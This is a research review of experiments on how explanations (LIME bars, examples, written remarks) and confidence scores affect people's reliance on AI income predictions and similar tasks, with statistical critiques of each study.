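*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses two boundaries to describe the problem. The task decision boundary separates people who earn above the threshold from those who don't, and the model decision boundary separates people the model labels "above" from those it labels "below". The model is wrong about everyone who falls between the two boundaries. Feature attributions come from the model alone, so they describe only the model's boundary, and readers have to supply their own idea of where the task boundary lies.

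Chen and colleagues prove that when people can see a model's prediction, an explanation derived only from the model can't help them understand the task or the model's errors better unless they already know something about the task. In their example, an alien sorts articles by topic without understanding human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model links this string of symbols to sports but can't tell whether that link is correct. Guo and colleagues later reached a similar result for an ideal agent that knows everything relevant, whereas Chen and colleagues' result also covers readers who know nothing.

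The paper calls the missing knowledge "intuition" and distinguishes two kinds. Intuitions about relevance are about which attributes should matter, such as the belief that education matters more than age. Intuitions about mechanism are about how attributes should matter, such as the belief that more education goes with higher income. The students were using an intuition about mechanism when they objected to a capital gain lowering someone's estimated chance of a high income.

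Either sort can be mistaken. A chart can also pass both checks when the prediction is wrong, if every attribute is relevant and points the right way but the model gives one of them too much weight. To catch that error, a reader needs to know roughly how long each bar should be.

### An income task with invented explanations

Chen and colleagues recruited 242 people through the research recruitment website Prolific to study how such intuitions affect reliance. Each participant judged eight profiles that gave only age and education. The people in the profiles were either 23 to 26 years old with a master's degree or 46 to 49 with only a middle school education, so one attribute always suggested a higher income and the other a lower one. The researchers made up the model's predictions and explanations so they could control whether each one agreed with common sense. Each explanation highlighted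 one attribute, which was presented as the key to the prediction.

Before starting, 136 of the participants answered questions about what affects income. Seventy of them believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. The table shows how often these 70 people agreed with the model.

| Prediction | Highlighted attribute | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| In line with education (master's "above", middle school "below") | Education | 90.7% |
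| In line with education | Age | 83.6% |
| In line with age (master's "below", middle school "above") | Age | 25.0% |
| In line with age | Education | 22.1% |

The top two rows contain the same predictions for the same kinds of people, so the seven-point difference (p = .017) is good evidence that the explanation had an effect. People agreed a little less when the stated reason was bad. Each row covers 140 decisions, so the difference amounts to ten decisions, eight of which concerned the young people with master's degrees.

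The bottom two rows show the same comparison for predictions that these participants would probably have rejected anyway. Agreement differed by only four decisions in 140 between an explanation that cited youth, a sensible reason to predict a low income, and one that cited a master's degree, an absurd reason. Changing the prediction shifted agreement by roughly 60 to 70 percentage points, compared with three to seven for changing the explanation. Participants mostly compared the prediction with what they already thought, and the explanation made only a small difference.

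The researchers invented the predictions, so the experiment measures agreement rather than whether people caught real errors. One highlighted attribute is also much easier to read than a chart of eight bars.

The other 106 participants saw the same profiles with age and education renamed "feature A" and "feature B", which removed any basis for intuition. According to the main text, they agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for people who saw the real names. That would fit the idea that people defer to the model when they know nothing about the features. But the appendix gives the group with renamed features agreement rates between 39% and 49% for every type of profile, which would reverse the result. The two sets of figures can't both be right, so this part of the experiment is weak evidence.

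### Thinking aloud with LIME bars

Chen and colleagues (2023), a team led by a different Chen, studied real predictions and asked people to think aloud. Half of the 26 participants did the income task, and the other half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Everyone judged 16 cases alone and then again with the model's predictions, six of which were wrong. For eight cases, they also saw LIME bars (or highlighted words, for the biographies). For each of the other eight, they saw two similar examples from the model's training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for both.

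In the income task, attribution bars barely changed participants' accuracy, but examples raised it from 61.1% to 71.1%. In the biography task, participants were right 60.0% of the time alone, 64.4% with highlighted words and 71.2% with examples. In both tasks, participants with examples were more accurate than participants alone or the model alone (62.5%), but the improvement over participants alone was statistically significant only for biographies (p = .04, compared with .07 for income).

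In the paper's income task, 13 people saw 39 wrong predictions with bars and followed 32 of them, an overreliance rate of 82%. They had already given the same wrong answer in 25 of the 39 cases when working alone, so much of this agreement did not come from the model. After seeing the predictions and bars, they gave up eight correct answers and corrected one wrong one. With examples, they followed 24 of 39 wrong predictions, giving up nine correct answers and correcting six wrong ones.

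In five of the eight cases where people shown the bars gave up a correct answer, they said they had little sense of what the answer should be and deferred to the model. In the other three, they found the explanation agreeable but had considered only some of the attributes. For two participants, knowledge of the job mattered more than skill at reading a chart. One, who was unfamiliar with an occupation, studied the bars for a long time, remarked that they did not "seem unbelievable", and accepted the prediction. The other, who knew something about truck drivers' pay, ignored the model.

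Bars also sometimes led people to reject correct predictions. In 48 cases where the participant and the model were both initially right, participants who saw bars switched to the wrong answer four times, mainly because they disagreed with a detail such as the exact weight of one attribute. Participants who saw examples never switched in 47 such cases. People often have a view about whether occupation matters more than age, but few can say by how much.

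Participants were poor judges of which display helped them. Eleven preferred the bars or highlighted words, ten preferred the examples and five had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred the bars had done better with the examples.

The researchers recruited participants through Twitter and a large technology company's internal message boards, and 73% of those they chose had graduate degrees. When asked about machine-learning tools, 42% called themselves experts and another 31% said they had used them often. Talking through each decision probably also made them more attentive than usual. Such people should read attribution bars better than typical crowdworkers do, so lack of effort or training can't easily explain why they missed errors. But each task had only 13 participants, and the sample is weak evidence of how common each reaction would be among the general public.

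The study had no prediction-only group, but bars and examples can still be compared because both came with predictions. However, the two displays contained different information. The examples included the true answers for two similar people, which are evidence about the task's boundary that bars calculated from the model can't provide.

### AI models in place of participants

In November 2026, *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley) repeated this income task with 14 AI models as the participants. The original profiles weren't available, so the paper reconstructed the task from the 1994 *Adult* records. Each model judged 416 cases under three conditions: without help, with a prediction and LIME contributions, and with a prediction and two similar examples. The prompt asked the model to act as a participant with some technical knowledge of machine learning.

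The order of the conditions by people's accuracy was examples, then no help, then LIME. The researchers tested whether the AI models' accuracy gave the same order. Four of the 14 models matched it: GPT-5 mini, Claude 4.8 Opus, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Mistral Small 3.2. One more had a tie between two conditions, and the remaining nine swapped one neighbouring pair. The rank correlation with the human order was positive for all 14 models, and for eight of them the whole 95% interval from resampling the answers was above zero.

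This test is lenient because three conditions can appear in only six orders, and half of those correlate positively with the human order. Random ordering would match it exactly about one time in six, or for two or three of the 14 AI models. The human order is also uncertain, since people's accuracy alone and with LIME differed by only half a point. An AI model that swaps those two conditions scores lower, even though the difference between them may not be real.

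Kenny and colleagues propose using AI models to shortlist explanation methods before testing them on people, which is a reasonable use of a result like this. They don't claim that the models reach their answers the same way people do. The models received the LIME contributions as numbers in text, so their results can't show what people notice in a chart or how much effort it takes to read one.

### Why balanced bars do not raise doubts

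Zhang and colleagues hoped that people would be cautious when a chart's bars for and against the prediction nearly cancel out. Chen and colleagues tested this in the 2023 study. They calculated the difference between the total of the bars on each side, and counted a chart as balanced if its difference was in the lowest quarter. This measure is rough because it leaves out the base value. The results below are sums of the counts in their paper for the income task.

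| Bars | Times shown | Model wrong | Wrong predictions that people overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly balanced | 33 | 20 (61%) | 4 of 20 |
| Clearly one-sided | 71 | 19 (27%) | 3 of 19 |

The model was wrong more than twice as often when the bars were balanced, so balance was a useful warning. But participants overruled wrong predictions about equally often whether or not the bars were balanced, and few commented on the balance. They did respond to a warning that was easy to see. When the model had been wrong about both similar examples, it was also wrong about the person in the profile all 13 times, and participants overruled it 11 times.

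One explanation is that people stop reading once the longest bar looks reasonable. In the IBM experiment, marital status often had the longest bar whether or not the model was confident, so a reader who checked only that bar would see nothing wrong. Results from two other studies fit this explanation. In the 2023 study, three people accepted a wrong prediction after considering only some attributes. In Chen and colleagues' 2022 experiment, people were more willing to accept a prediction if the highlighted reason was sensible, an effect of seven points. Neither study tested the effect of marital status specifically. A better test would keep the prediction and the total fixed while changing which attribute had the longest bar.

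Another explanation is that adding up bars is too much work. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on this in *CoAX*. They asked 20 university students to think aloud while guessing what a model had predicted, given five attributes and some kind of explanation. All the students who saw bars pointing for or against an answer settled on adding them up roughly. They often looked only at the longest bars and considered the shorter ones if the result seemed close. One just noted that there was more blue than red.

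The researchers turned the students' methods into a computer model of human reasoning, also called CoAX, and fitted it to the answers of 335 people recruited online. Some of these people worked with *Adult* records, and others with data on wine or forests. When the bars are visible, CoAX treats a person's guess as a matter of chance that depends on the total:

chance of guessing "above" = 1 / (1 + exp(−ζ × sum of the bars))

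Here ζ (zeta) is the person's sensitivity to the total. If ζ is 1, the person guesses "above" 88% of the time when the total is +2 and 52% of the time when it is +0.1. If ζ is close to 0, the person guesses almost at random.

For people who saw no explanation, or only the size of each attribute's influence, CoAX compares the new case with remembered ones, giving more weight to those that are similar and recent. Across conditions, CoAX's accuracy correlated almost perfectly with people's (r = .99). Its results were more mixed for individual answers from people with signed bars. It assigned higher probabilities to their actual answers than a small neural network did, but scored worse than the network on a measure that penalizes extra parameters.

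The adding-up method best fitted the answers of everyone who could see signed bars, except those whose answers looked random. So people can roughly combine bars when they need to. But Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked them to guess the model's answer, which they could work out from the total. In the income experiments on reliance, the screen already shows the model's answer, so the only reason to add up the bars is to find out how close the model came to giving the other one. Most people may never think of doing this. Weerts and colleagues' students reported about as much mental effort with SHAP charts as without them, as one would expect if few of them were adding up the bars.

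CoAX assumes that people shown signed bars use all of them, so it can't show how much effort it takes to add them up. It leaves out the students' habit of looking only at the longest bars, which is the shortcut most likely to make people miss that the positive and negative bars balance.

Some readers may also ignore the bars altogether. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found this mainly with unsigned importance scores, which show the size of each attribute's influence but not its direction. In 22% to 35% of sessions with these scores, depending on the data set, people's answers best fitted a method that used the attributes but not the explanation. They found no such sessions when signed bars were visible. However, the researchers had turned away 165 people who failed questions about how to read the display, and the answers of 14.2% of those who remained looked random. A study without this screening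 would probably include more people who ignore the bars.

Participants in the 2023 study discussed the bars at length, so ignoring them can't be the main reason. Some did skip the explanation when they were sure of an answer and the model agreed. This saves time, but people who do it miss errors they share with the model. On the income task, people with bars corrected only one of 25 such errors.

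### Reasons in words

If bars fail only because charts are hard to read, giving similar reasons in plain sentences should help. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Text to Trust* by having OpenAI's GPT-4 write a remark about each attribute in a profile, such as that ten years of education makes an income over $50,000 less likely. GPT-4 had no access to the prediction model's workings, so its remarks were plausible reasons, not true attributions.

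In the first experiment, 134 people did the income task. One group saw only the prediction, one saw all seven remarks at once, and one saw remarks one at a time in random order. Neither accuracy nor overreliance differed significantly among the groups. With only 41 to 48 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but it provides no evidence that wording alone solves the problem.

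Li and colleagues then used software to choose the remarks. It predicted what each person would answer without help, combined this with the model's prediction to estimate the correct answer, and picked the remarks most likely to move the person towards that estimate. In a second experiment, 447 people did the income task. Those shown the chosen remarks overrelied on the model less than every other group that saw its predictions (p between .011 and .034). They were also more accurate than people shown no remarks, remarks in random order, or remarks in order of their LIME scores. The researchers report no significant gain in accuracy over showing all the remarks at once.

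The software showed about three remarks per profile, while people in the random-order group read nearly five. To check whether reading fewer remarks explained the improvement, the researchers ran a third experiment in which every group saw the same number. People whose remarks the software had chosen were still more accurate than those who saw remarks in random order (p = .044) or in order of LIME score (p = .032), so reading less can't explain the whole improvement.

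The content of the chosen remarks suggests a better explanation: they in effect passed on the software's hidden judgement of whether the prediction was reliable. On the income task, 64% of the remarks shown supported the prediction when the software's estimate matched it, but only 11% did when the estimate differed. Readers no longer had to notice that the evidence was mixed, because the software showed them mostly one side. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to push people towards unfair decisions, such as harsher treatment of certain groups of defendants.

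## When a confidence score misleads

People who use a confidence score depend on an estimate they can't check, and sometimes it misleads them. Even a calibrated score can do this, because one in ten predictions scored at 90% is still wrong. An uncalibrated score misleads people more often, and usually in the same direction.

### Errors with high scores and errors with low scores

Behzad and colleagues designed their 2025 experiment to separate the errors a model makes with low confidence from those it makes with high confidence. They recruited 272 people through Prolific, about 54 for each of five groups, to judge whether Californians surveyed in 2018 earned more than $80,000. One group worked without a model. The other four saw a model's prediction, and three of these also saw one measure of its reliability: its overall accuracy of 80%, its confidence score for the profile, or its accuracy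 on similar people. Everyone learned after each profile whether they had been right.

The model made eight errors in the main task. Four had confidence scores below 80%, low enough to warn people, and four had misleading scores above 80%. The table's accuracy figures are group averages. Its other columns are approximate rates for a participant of average age and practice score, calculated from the researchers' regression results.

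| Display | Accuracy | Followed correct predictions | Followed errors with low scores | Followed errors with high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% | 93% | 62% | 84% |
| With overall accuracy | 79.6% | 94% | 70% | 88% |
| With confidence score | 82.5% | 96% | 50% | 94% |
| With accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 97% | 48% | 91% |

Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw the confidence score had 39% lower odds of following a wrong prediction when its score was low, but 2.8 times the odds when its score was high. For people who saw the model's accuracy on similar people, the odds were 45% lower when the score was low and 1.9 times as high when it was high. All four differences were statistically significant.

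The two effects nearly cancelled out. Across all eight errors, neither display significantly changed how often people followed the model, and accuracy rose mainly because people followed its correct predictions more often. This balance depends on the researchers having chosen equal numbers of flagged and hidden errors. Showing the scores would help more if most of a model's errors had low scores.

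Even people who saw no score followed the model's wrong predictions 84% of the time when the score was high, and 62% of the time when it was lower. People probably misjudged the high-score profiles for the same reasons the model did. Seeing the score then made people surer of a mistake that many would have made anyway. But each percentage is based on only four profiles, so another set of errors could give quite different rates.

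The accuracy gain is also uncertain. The groups that saw the confidence score or the model's accuracy on similar people did significantly better than the group without a model, but the researchers recruited that last group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. A fairer comparison is with people who saw only the prediction. The group that saw the confidence score did about 3.5 points better than they did, and the published figures imply a p-value of about .04 for this difference, or .05 after adjusting for age and practice scores. This is suggestive evidence of a gain, but the 2020 IBM experiment found none.

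### A second model that predicts the first one's errors

To produce the figure for similar people, Behzad and colleagues ran the income model, a random forest, on its own training records and marked each prediction right or wrong. They then trained a decision tree to predict those marks from the person's attributes. The forest was right on 90% of these records, so a tree could have scored 90% by always answering "right". To prevent this, they trained the tree on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. It was correct 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing on a balanced set.

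A decision tree sorts people with a series of questions, and each path through the questions ends in a group of similar people. This tree had 517 nodes, which makes about 260 groups. For each profile, participants saw the share of its group that the forest had classified correctly, for example 82.5%. Behzad and colleagues don't say which records they used to calculate these shares. If they used the training records, the figures would be too high, because the forest was right on only 80% of new records.

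The tree's questions could also have shown people why an error was likely. The researchers considered displaying them but decided this would be too much information, so participants saw only the percentage.

People who saw this percentage followed slightly fewer errors of both kinds than people who saw the confidence score, but neither difference was statistically significant. Behzad and colleagues take the differences as a sign of better trust calibration, though accuracy was one point lower in the group that saw the percentage. The groups also didn't differ significantly when asked whether the AI knew its own limitations.

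No group saw feature attributions, so the experiment can't show whether an attribution chart would have helped people catch errors that came with high confidence scores. A chart would be most useful for those errors, because it might reveal a bad reason for the prediction when the score gives no warning.

### Scores that are consistently too high or too low

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when confidence scores are biased. Its 126 participants had to identify which of three cities a photo showed. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence score was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third.

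People who saw inflated confidence scores accepted wrong advice more often, with a misuse rate of 41% compared with 28% for those who saw calibrated scores. The AI's help raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points with calibrated scores, 7.2 with inflated scores and 6.5 with scores that were too low. Only 26% of those who saw inflated scores recognised that the AI was overconfident, and 29% of those who saw scores that were too low recognised that it was underconfident.

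People's ratings of their trust in the AI didn't differ significantly among the three groups either. In 2025, Nizri and colleagues likewise found that calibrating a model's probabilities for rain forecasts and loans had no apparent effect on how much people said they trusted it. Developers therefore can't expect to learn from user complaints that a score is badly calibrated.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during a practice phase. About three-quarters now recognised the bias. They accepted wrong advice from the overconfident AI less often, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of its correct advice, so their final accuracy did not significantly improve. The predictions were as accurate as before and the warning concerned only the confidence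 scores, but people applied it to both.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference between the effects of calibrated and miscalibrated confidence, though for logic puzzles rather than income prediction. In the study, 184 people attempted 20 puzzles, each with five possible answers, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles and expressed high, medium or low confidence in words. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI's confidence was calibrated and by only 2 points where it was miscalibrated.

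The size of this difference depends on an unusual definition of calibration. Fregosi and colleagues called a single piece of advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated otherwise. High confidence therefore always meant right advice in the calibrated set and wrong advice in the miscalibrated set. Real confidence scores are somewhere in between, so a developer who calibrated a model's scores should expect a much smaller gain. The two kinds of advice also came with different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so the puzzles themselves may explain some of the difference.

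The researchers also measured two kinds of mistake:

| Measure | What it compares | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Giving up a right answer for wrong advice, against keeping it | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice, against correcting it | 0.54 | 6.29 |

People abandoned a right answer roughly one time in eight when wrong advice came with low confidence, and nearly one time in three when it came with high confidence. They kept a wrong answer about five times in six when right advice came with low confidence, and a little over one time in three when it came with high confidence.

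These figures mostly show that people follow confident advice more than hesitant advice. When the advice is wrong, "miscalibrated" and "high confidence" describe the same cases, so the automation bias is 0.46 for both. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed when confidence and correctness didn't match, because participants rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful than miscalibrated advice (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But participants also rated confident advice as more useful than hesitant advice (2.48 against 1.87), so calibrated advice could have scored higher because more of it was confident.

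### A case for exaggerated confidence

Exaggerating an AI's confidence might help people who make too little use of its good advice. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on four tasks, including census income prediction. They used thousands of earlier decisions to model how people use advice, then used that model to work out how much to raise the displayed confidence. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and the adjustment never changed which answer it recommended.

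Exaggerated confidence raised people's final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. The gains were larger for paintings and city photos, where the advice was right about 90% of the time, than for incomes and sarcasm, where it was right 78% of the time. With all the data combined, the gain was significant (p = .009). But the combined data include a British sample that did only the painting and photo tasks, so this result is weak evidence about incomes.

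On the painting task, the advice was right 90% of the time, and people working alone were right 64% of the time. On the census task, the advice was right 78% of the time and people alone 70%, so the extra errors people accept cancel more of the benefit. In a simulation by Vodrahalli and colleagues, exaggerating the advice's confidence added 3.1 points to final accuracy when the advice was right 85% of the time, but only 0.7 points when it was right 75% of the time.

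The later experiments by Li and colleagues and by Fregosi and colleagues used AIs that were right only 70% and 50% of the time, and misplaced confidence reduced the benefit of the AIs' advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that exaggerated scores can mislead people, and say their method is not yet suitable for practical use.

### Learning to correct a biased score

People can learn to adjust for a biased score if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, and its confidence score. In each of 50 trials, participants judged whether the AI was right and then learned the truth. The AI was right half the time. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the scores meant.

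| Scores | Accuracy in the first ten trials | Accuracy in the last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, with high scores for wrong answers | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people given scores that were too high or too low did as well as people given standard scores. Reversed scores were much harder to learn. Of the people given them, 44% still had an accuracy of 60% or less over the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

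Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula for how people translate a displayed score into their own estimate of the AI's reliability:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of displayed confidence

Here b is a person's basic trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its scores. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w 0.69. A displayed score of 50% has log-odds of 0, so people treated it as about 65%. After each trial, the formula adjusts both numbers according to how wrong the person's estimate was. People only have to lower b to correct for scores that are too high, but to use reversed scores they have to make w negative, which means giving up the belief that a higher score means the AI is more likely to be right. People who failed to learn the reversed scores ended with w close to zero, so they were practically ignoring the score.

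This experiment made learning unusually easy because people had only the score to consider and got immediate feedback. The scores also separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer would have judged 97% of the AI's answers correctly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this kind of separation "metacognitive sensitivity" and predicts that a less accurate AI could lead to better joint decisions if its metacognitive sensitivity were higher. People can learn to subtract 15 points if every score is 15 points too high, but scores that are similar for right and wrong predictions can't help them tell the two apart.

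Feedback also does little to stop people from following occasional errors with high scores. Participants in Behzad and colleagues' study got feedback on all 50 profiles, including the ten for practice, and still followed the high-confidence errors more often when they could see the score. They had no good reason to distrust high scores in general, because doing so would have led them to reject many correct predictions.

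### How the AI's confidence affects people's own

A score can also mislead people about their own judgment. *As Confidence Aligns* describes an experiment in which 270 people judged 120 profiles from the *Adult* data in three stages of 40. They worked alone in the first and third stages. In the second, they gave their own answer before seeing an AI's prediction and confidence score. Throughout, they rated how sure they were of their own answers. The AI was right on 80% of the second-stage profiles and its average confidence was 80.4%, so its scores were accurate on average.

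The researchers measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's. The gap narrowed by about 0.4 standard deviations in the second stage. In the third, without the AI, it was still about 0.3 standard deviations narrower than at the start. Half of the participants learned after every profile whether they had been right, and their third-stage gap no longer differed significantly from their first. For the other half, who got no feedback, the narrowing persisted and did not fade significantly.

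The AI's role made no significant difference. It advised one-third of the participants. For another third, the computer used the person's answer or the AI's, whichever had the higher confidence. The rest gave their own answers but watched the AI make the final decisions.

Most participants judged their own accuracy less well when their confidence moved closer to the AI's. Without help, participants were right on 64% of the profiles on average. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time might feel 72% sure. If their confidence rises to 76% after they see the AI's scores, it is closer to the AI's but further from their actual accuracy. The effect helped the 25 people who were overconfident and more confident than the AI, because moving closer to the AI's confidence lowered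 their own.

In the first stage, people who were more accurate also tended to be more confident, but the correlation was weak (r = .17). It was no longer significant in the second and third stages, though the researchers don't report a test of whether it fell significantly.

Among the 90 people the AI advised, those who judged their own accuracy less well were more likely to stay wrong when the AI was right (r = .34) and less likely to give up a right answer when it was wrong (r = −.23). Their final accuracy was also lower (r = −.22). Most of them were overconfident, which would explain why they resisted both good and bad advice. A high score may therefore be partly self-defeating, because it may make people surer of their own answers as well as the AI's. These correlations don't show that the AI's scores caused the errors.

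The experiment had no group that completed all three stages without an AI, so some of the change could be due to practice. The gap narrowed when the AI's scores appeared, which is some evidence against this. The researchers also point out that some people who had been more confident than the AI became less confident, so the AI didn't make everyone feel surer. That is weaker evidence, because people with unusually high averages in one stage tend to have less extreme ones in the next, whatever they see. Feedback seems to limit the effect, and training people to judge their own confidence is another possible remedy.

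### Explaining the score

If people can't tell whether a score is reasonable, a designer could show them what it depends on. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, proposed to do this with counterfactuals, which are changes to a case that would alter the model's confidence. Their software looks for an altered profile, x′, that makes this total as small as possible:

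distance between x and x′ + |U(x′) − T|

Here x is the real profile, U is the model's confidence and T is a target the user can choose. The altered profile must get the same prediction as x, with confidence below T if the user asks why the confidence isn't lower, or above T if they ask why it isn't higher.

In one example, the model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a married 63-year-old service worker who works 12 hours a week earns less than $50,000. If he were a manager, the prediction would stay the same but the confidence would fall to 30.1%.

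These scores are the difference between the probabilities of the two answers, not the probability of the predicted answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022), gives the formula as U = |2P − 1|, where P is the probability of one of the answers. The service worker's 57.8% therefore corresponds to a 79% probability of earning below the threshold, and the manager's 30.1% to 65%. Readers who took either score as the chance that the prediction was right would greatly underestimate the model's certainty.

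Le and colleagues tested the idea with the *Adult* census records, asking participants to compare the model's confidence across profiles rather than guess incomes. Each of ten questions showed three profiles with the same prediction, and participants picked the one they thought the model was most confident about or said that they didn't have enough information. They gained a point for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one. The 90 participants, all experienced Mechanical Turk workers, formed three groups of 30. One group saw no explanation, one saw a table of altered profiles with their confidence scores, and one saw a graph of how the confidence changed with an attribute. Another 90 people did the same task for predictions about whether employees would leave their company.

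On both sets of records, both kinds of explanation improved people's answers and raised their trust in the model (p < .005). People who saw the graph didn't answer significantly better or worse than people who saw the table. On the income records, the graph group reported more trust and satisfaction, but on the employee records these differences weren't significant.

These results support the method less than they seem to. Participants who got no explanation also saw no confidence scores, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the counterfactuals from that of seeing some scores. The explanations also often came close to giving the answer. When a question about incomes depended on a category such as occupation, 89% of the correct responses that the researchers analysed came from reading the answer off the examples. Participants rated their trust in the model as a whole, so the ratings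 can't show that their trust was better calibrated.

Participants' written comments also showed that some misread the displays. Some chose the profile with the lowest confidence when the question asked for the highest, or reversed the direction of a trend. Others refused to answer when a profile's value was outside the graph's range. In one question where two occupations had scores of 93% and 91%, five people with the table picked the wrong one.

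Le and colleagues did not test whether counterfactuals improve people's decisions, leaving that to future work. Counterfactuals, like attribution bars, describe only the model, so a reader would still need to know something about how much managers who work 12 hours a week earn to judge whether the model's confidence should be lower for them.

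## Why better-matched reliance may not make decisions more accurate

In Experiment 1 of the 2020 IBM study, the confidence score changed which predictions people accepted but did not measurably change their accuracy. People alone were right on 65% of the profiles, and the model was right on 75%. Zhang and colleagues had expected the score to make people more accurate by helping them know when to take the model's answer and when to keep their own.

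People with the model's help also weren't more accurate than the model alone on low-confidence profiles, where it makes most of its mistakes, though the researchers had expected them to be. Final accuracy rose steeply with the model's confidence (F(4,256) = 79.6, p < .001), but it rose whether or not people could see the score, because the profiles with high scores were easier for everyone.

Zhang and colleagues call the result "puzzling". Their explanation starts from the fact that people were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, though the gap was smaller at low confidence.

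### What a switch is worth

Take the profiles in one confidence band. Let h be the person's accuracy on them without help and a the model's. When the two disagree, exactly one is right. Let q be the share of profiles on which only the model is right, and p the share on which only the person is right. On all other profiles they give the same answer, so the gap in accuracy comes entirely from the disagreements:

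a − h = q − p

Now let s be the person's switch percentage, written as a fraction, and assume that within the band they switch equally often whether or not the model is right. They correct s × q of the answers and spoil s × p of them, which gives:

final accuracy = h + s × (q − p) = h + s × (a − h)

The same formula works for the participants who couldn't see the predictions, if s is the share of profiles they handed over to the model.

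Final accuracy therefore changes linearly with how often a person switches to the model's prediction, from h if they never switch to a if they always do. If the model is more accurate than the person in every confidence band, the best policy is to switch every time, even when the model's confidence is 51%. Trust calibration is then the wrong goal, because a person who ignored the score and always followed the model would be more accurate than one who switched less often when confidence was low.

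### A gain too small to see

The following numbers are invented, but the average accuracies (66% for the person and 75% for the model) are close to those in the experiment. The profiles are split equally between a high and a low confidence band, and seeing the score makes the person switch more often in the high band and less often in the low one.

| Band | Person alone | Model | Switch percentage without and with the score | Final accuracy without and with the score |
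|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 80% | 95% | 40%, then 70% | 86.0%, then 90.5% |
| Low confidence | 52% | 55% | 40%, then 30% | 53.2%, then 52.9% |
| Average | 66% | 75% | 40%, then 50% | 69.6%, then 71.7% |

This is a large improvement in trust calibration, since the gap in switching rates between the two bands rises from zero to 40 points. But accuracy rises by only 2.1 points. All of that gain comes from the high band, where following the model more raises the person's accuracy by 4.5 points. The extra caution in the low band lowers accuracy there by 0.3 points.

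An experiment of this size would probably miss such a gain. Chance alone makes a person's score over 40 profiles vary by six or seven points. With 36 people on each side of the comparison, a true gain of 2.1 points would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in four. An 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 175 people on each side. The IBM result is therefore as consistent with a small gain as with no gain.

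### When the person is the better judge

Suppose instead that the person is right on 65% of the low-confidence profiles, while the model is still right on 55%. Switching now lowers accuracy in that band, so reducing the switch percentage from 40% to 30%, as before, raises final accuracy there from 61% to 62%. Accuracy over both bands rises from 73.5% to 76.3%. The total gain is only slightly larger than in the first example, but the person is now more accurate than the model, which is right on 75% of profiles. That was impossible in the first example. Someone who always switched in the high band and never in the low one would reach 80%.

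The benefit of calibration therefore depends on whether people judge some profiles better than the model does, and on whether the score is low for those profiles. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites a consistent finding by Vaccaro and colleagues from 2024 that combining people with AI is more likely to help when the people are the better judges. This may also help explain why Behzad and colleagues saw signs of an accuracy gain from confidence scores in 2025, since their participants were nearly as accurate as the model without help.

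The IBM task gave people little chance to outperform the model. They saw the same eight attributes as the full model, and the hints beside those attributes came from the model's own training data. If a well-calibrated model already uses all the information in the attributes, nobody can beat it by studying the same profile, because the remaining uncertainty comes from things the profile omits, such as the employer or the city. When the model lacked marital status, people could still see it, but this was apparently not enough of an advantage.

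### How far the errors overlap

Even a person who relied on the model in exactly the right cases would be wrong on profiles that both they and the model got wrong. The highest possible accuracy is therefore a + p, where a is the model's accuracy and p is the share of profiles that only the person gets right.

If people and the model in the IBM experiment had made unrelated errors, people would have been right on 65% of the profiles the model missed, or 16% of all profiles. Following the model only when it was right would then have produced 91% accuracy. If people had missed every profile the model missed, the same strategy would have produced 75%, the same as the model alone. Zhang and colleagues believe the errors largely overlapped, but they don't report how often people were right when the model was wrong.

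*As Confidence Aligns*, the 2025 experiment on the same census records, reports enough figures for a rough estimate of how much accuracy people could gain by following the AI only when it was right. Among the people who received AI advice, the first and final answers both matched the AI's prediction in 69% of trials, so people initially disagreed with it in at most 31%. The AI was right on 80% of these profiles. If these people were right on 64% by themselves, the average for the whole sample, and their errors were unrelated to the AI's, they would have disagreed with it in about 42% of trials. With disagreement at 31%, only the person was right on about 7% of profiles, compared with 13% if the errors were unrelated. Always choosing correctly between the two answers would then have produced 87% accuracy, seven points above the AI.

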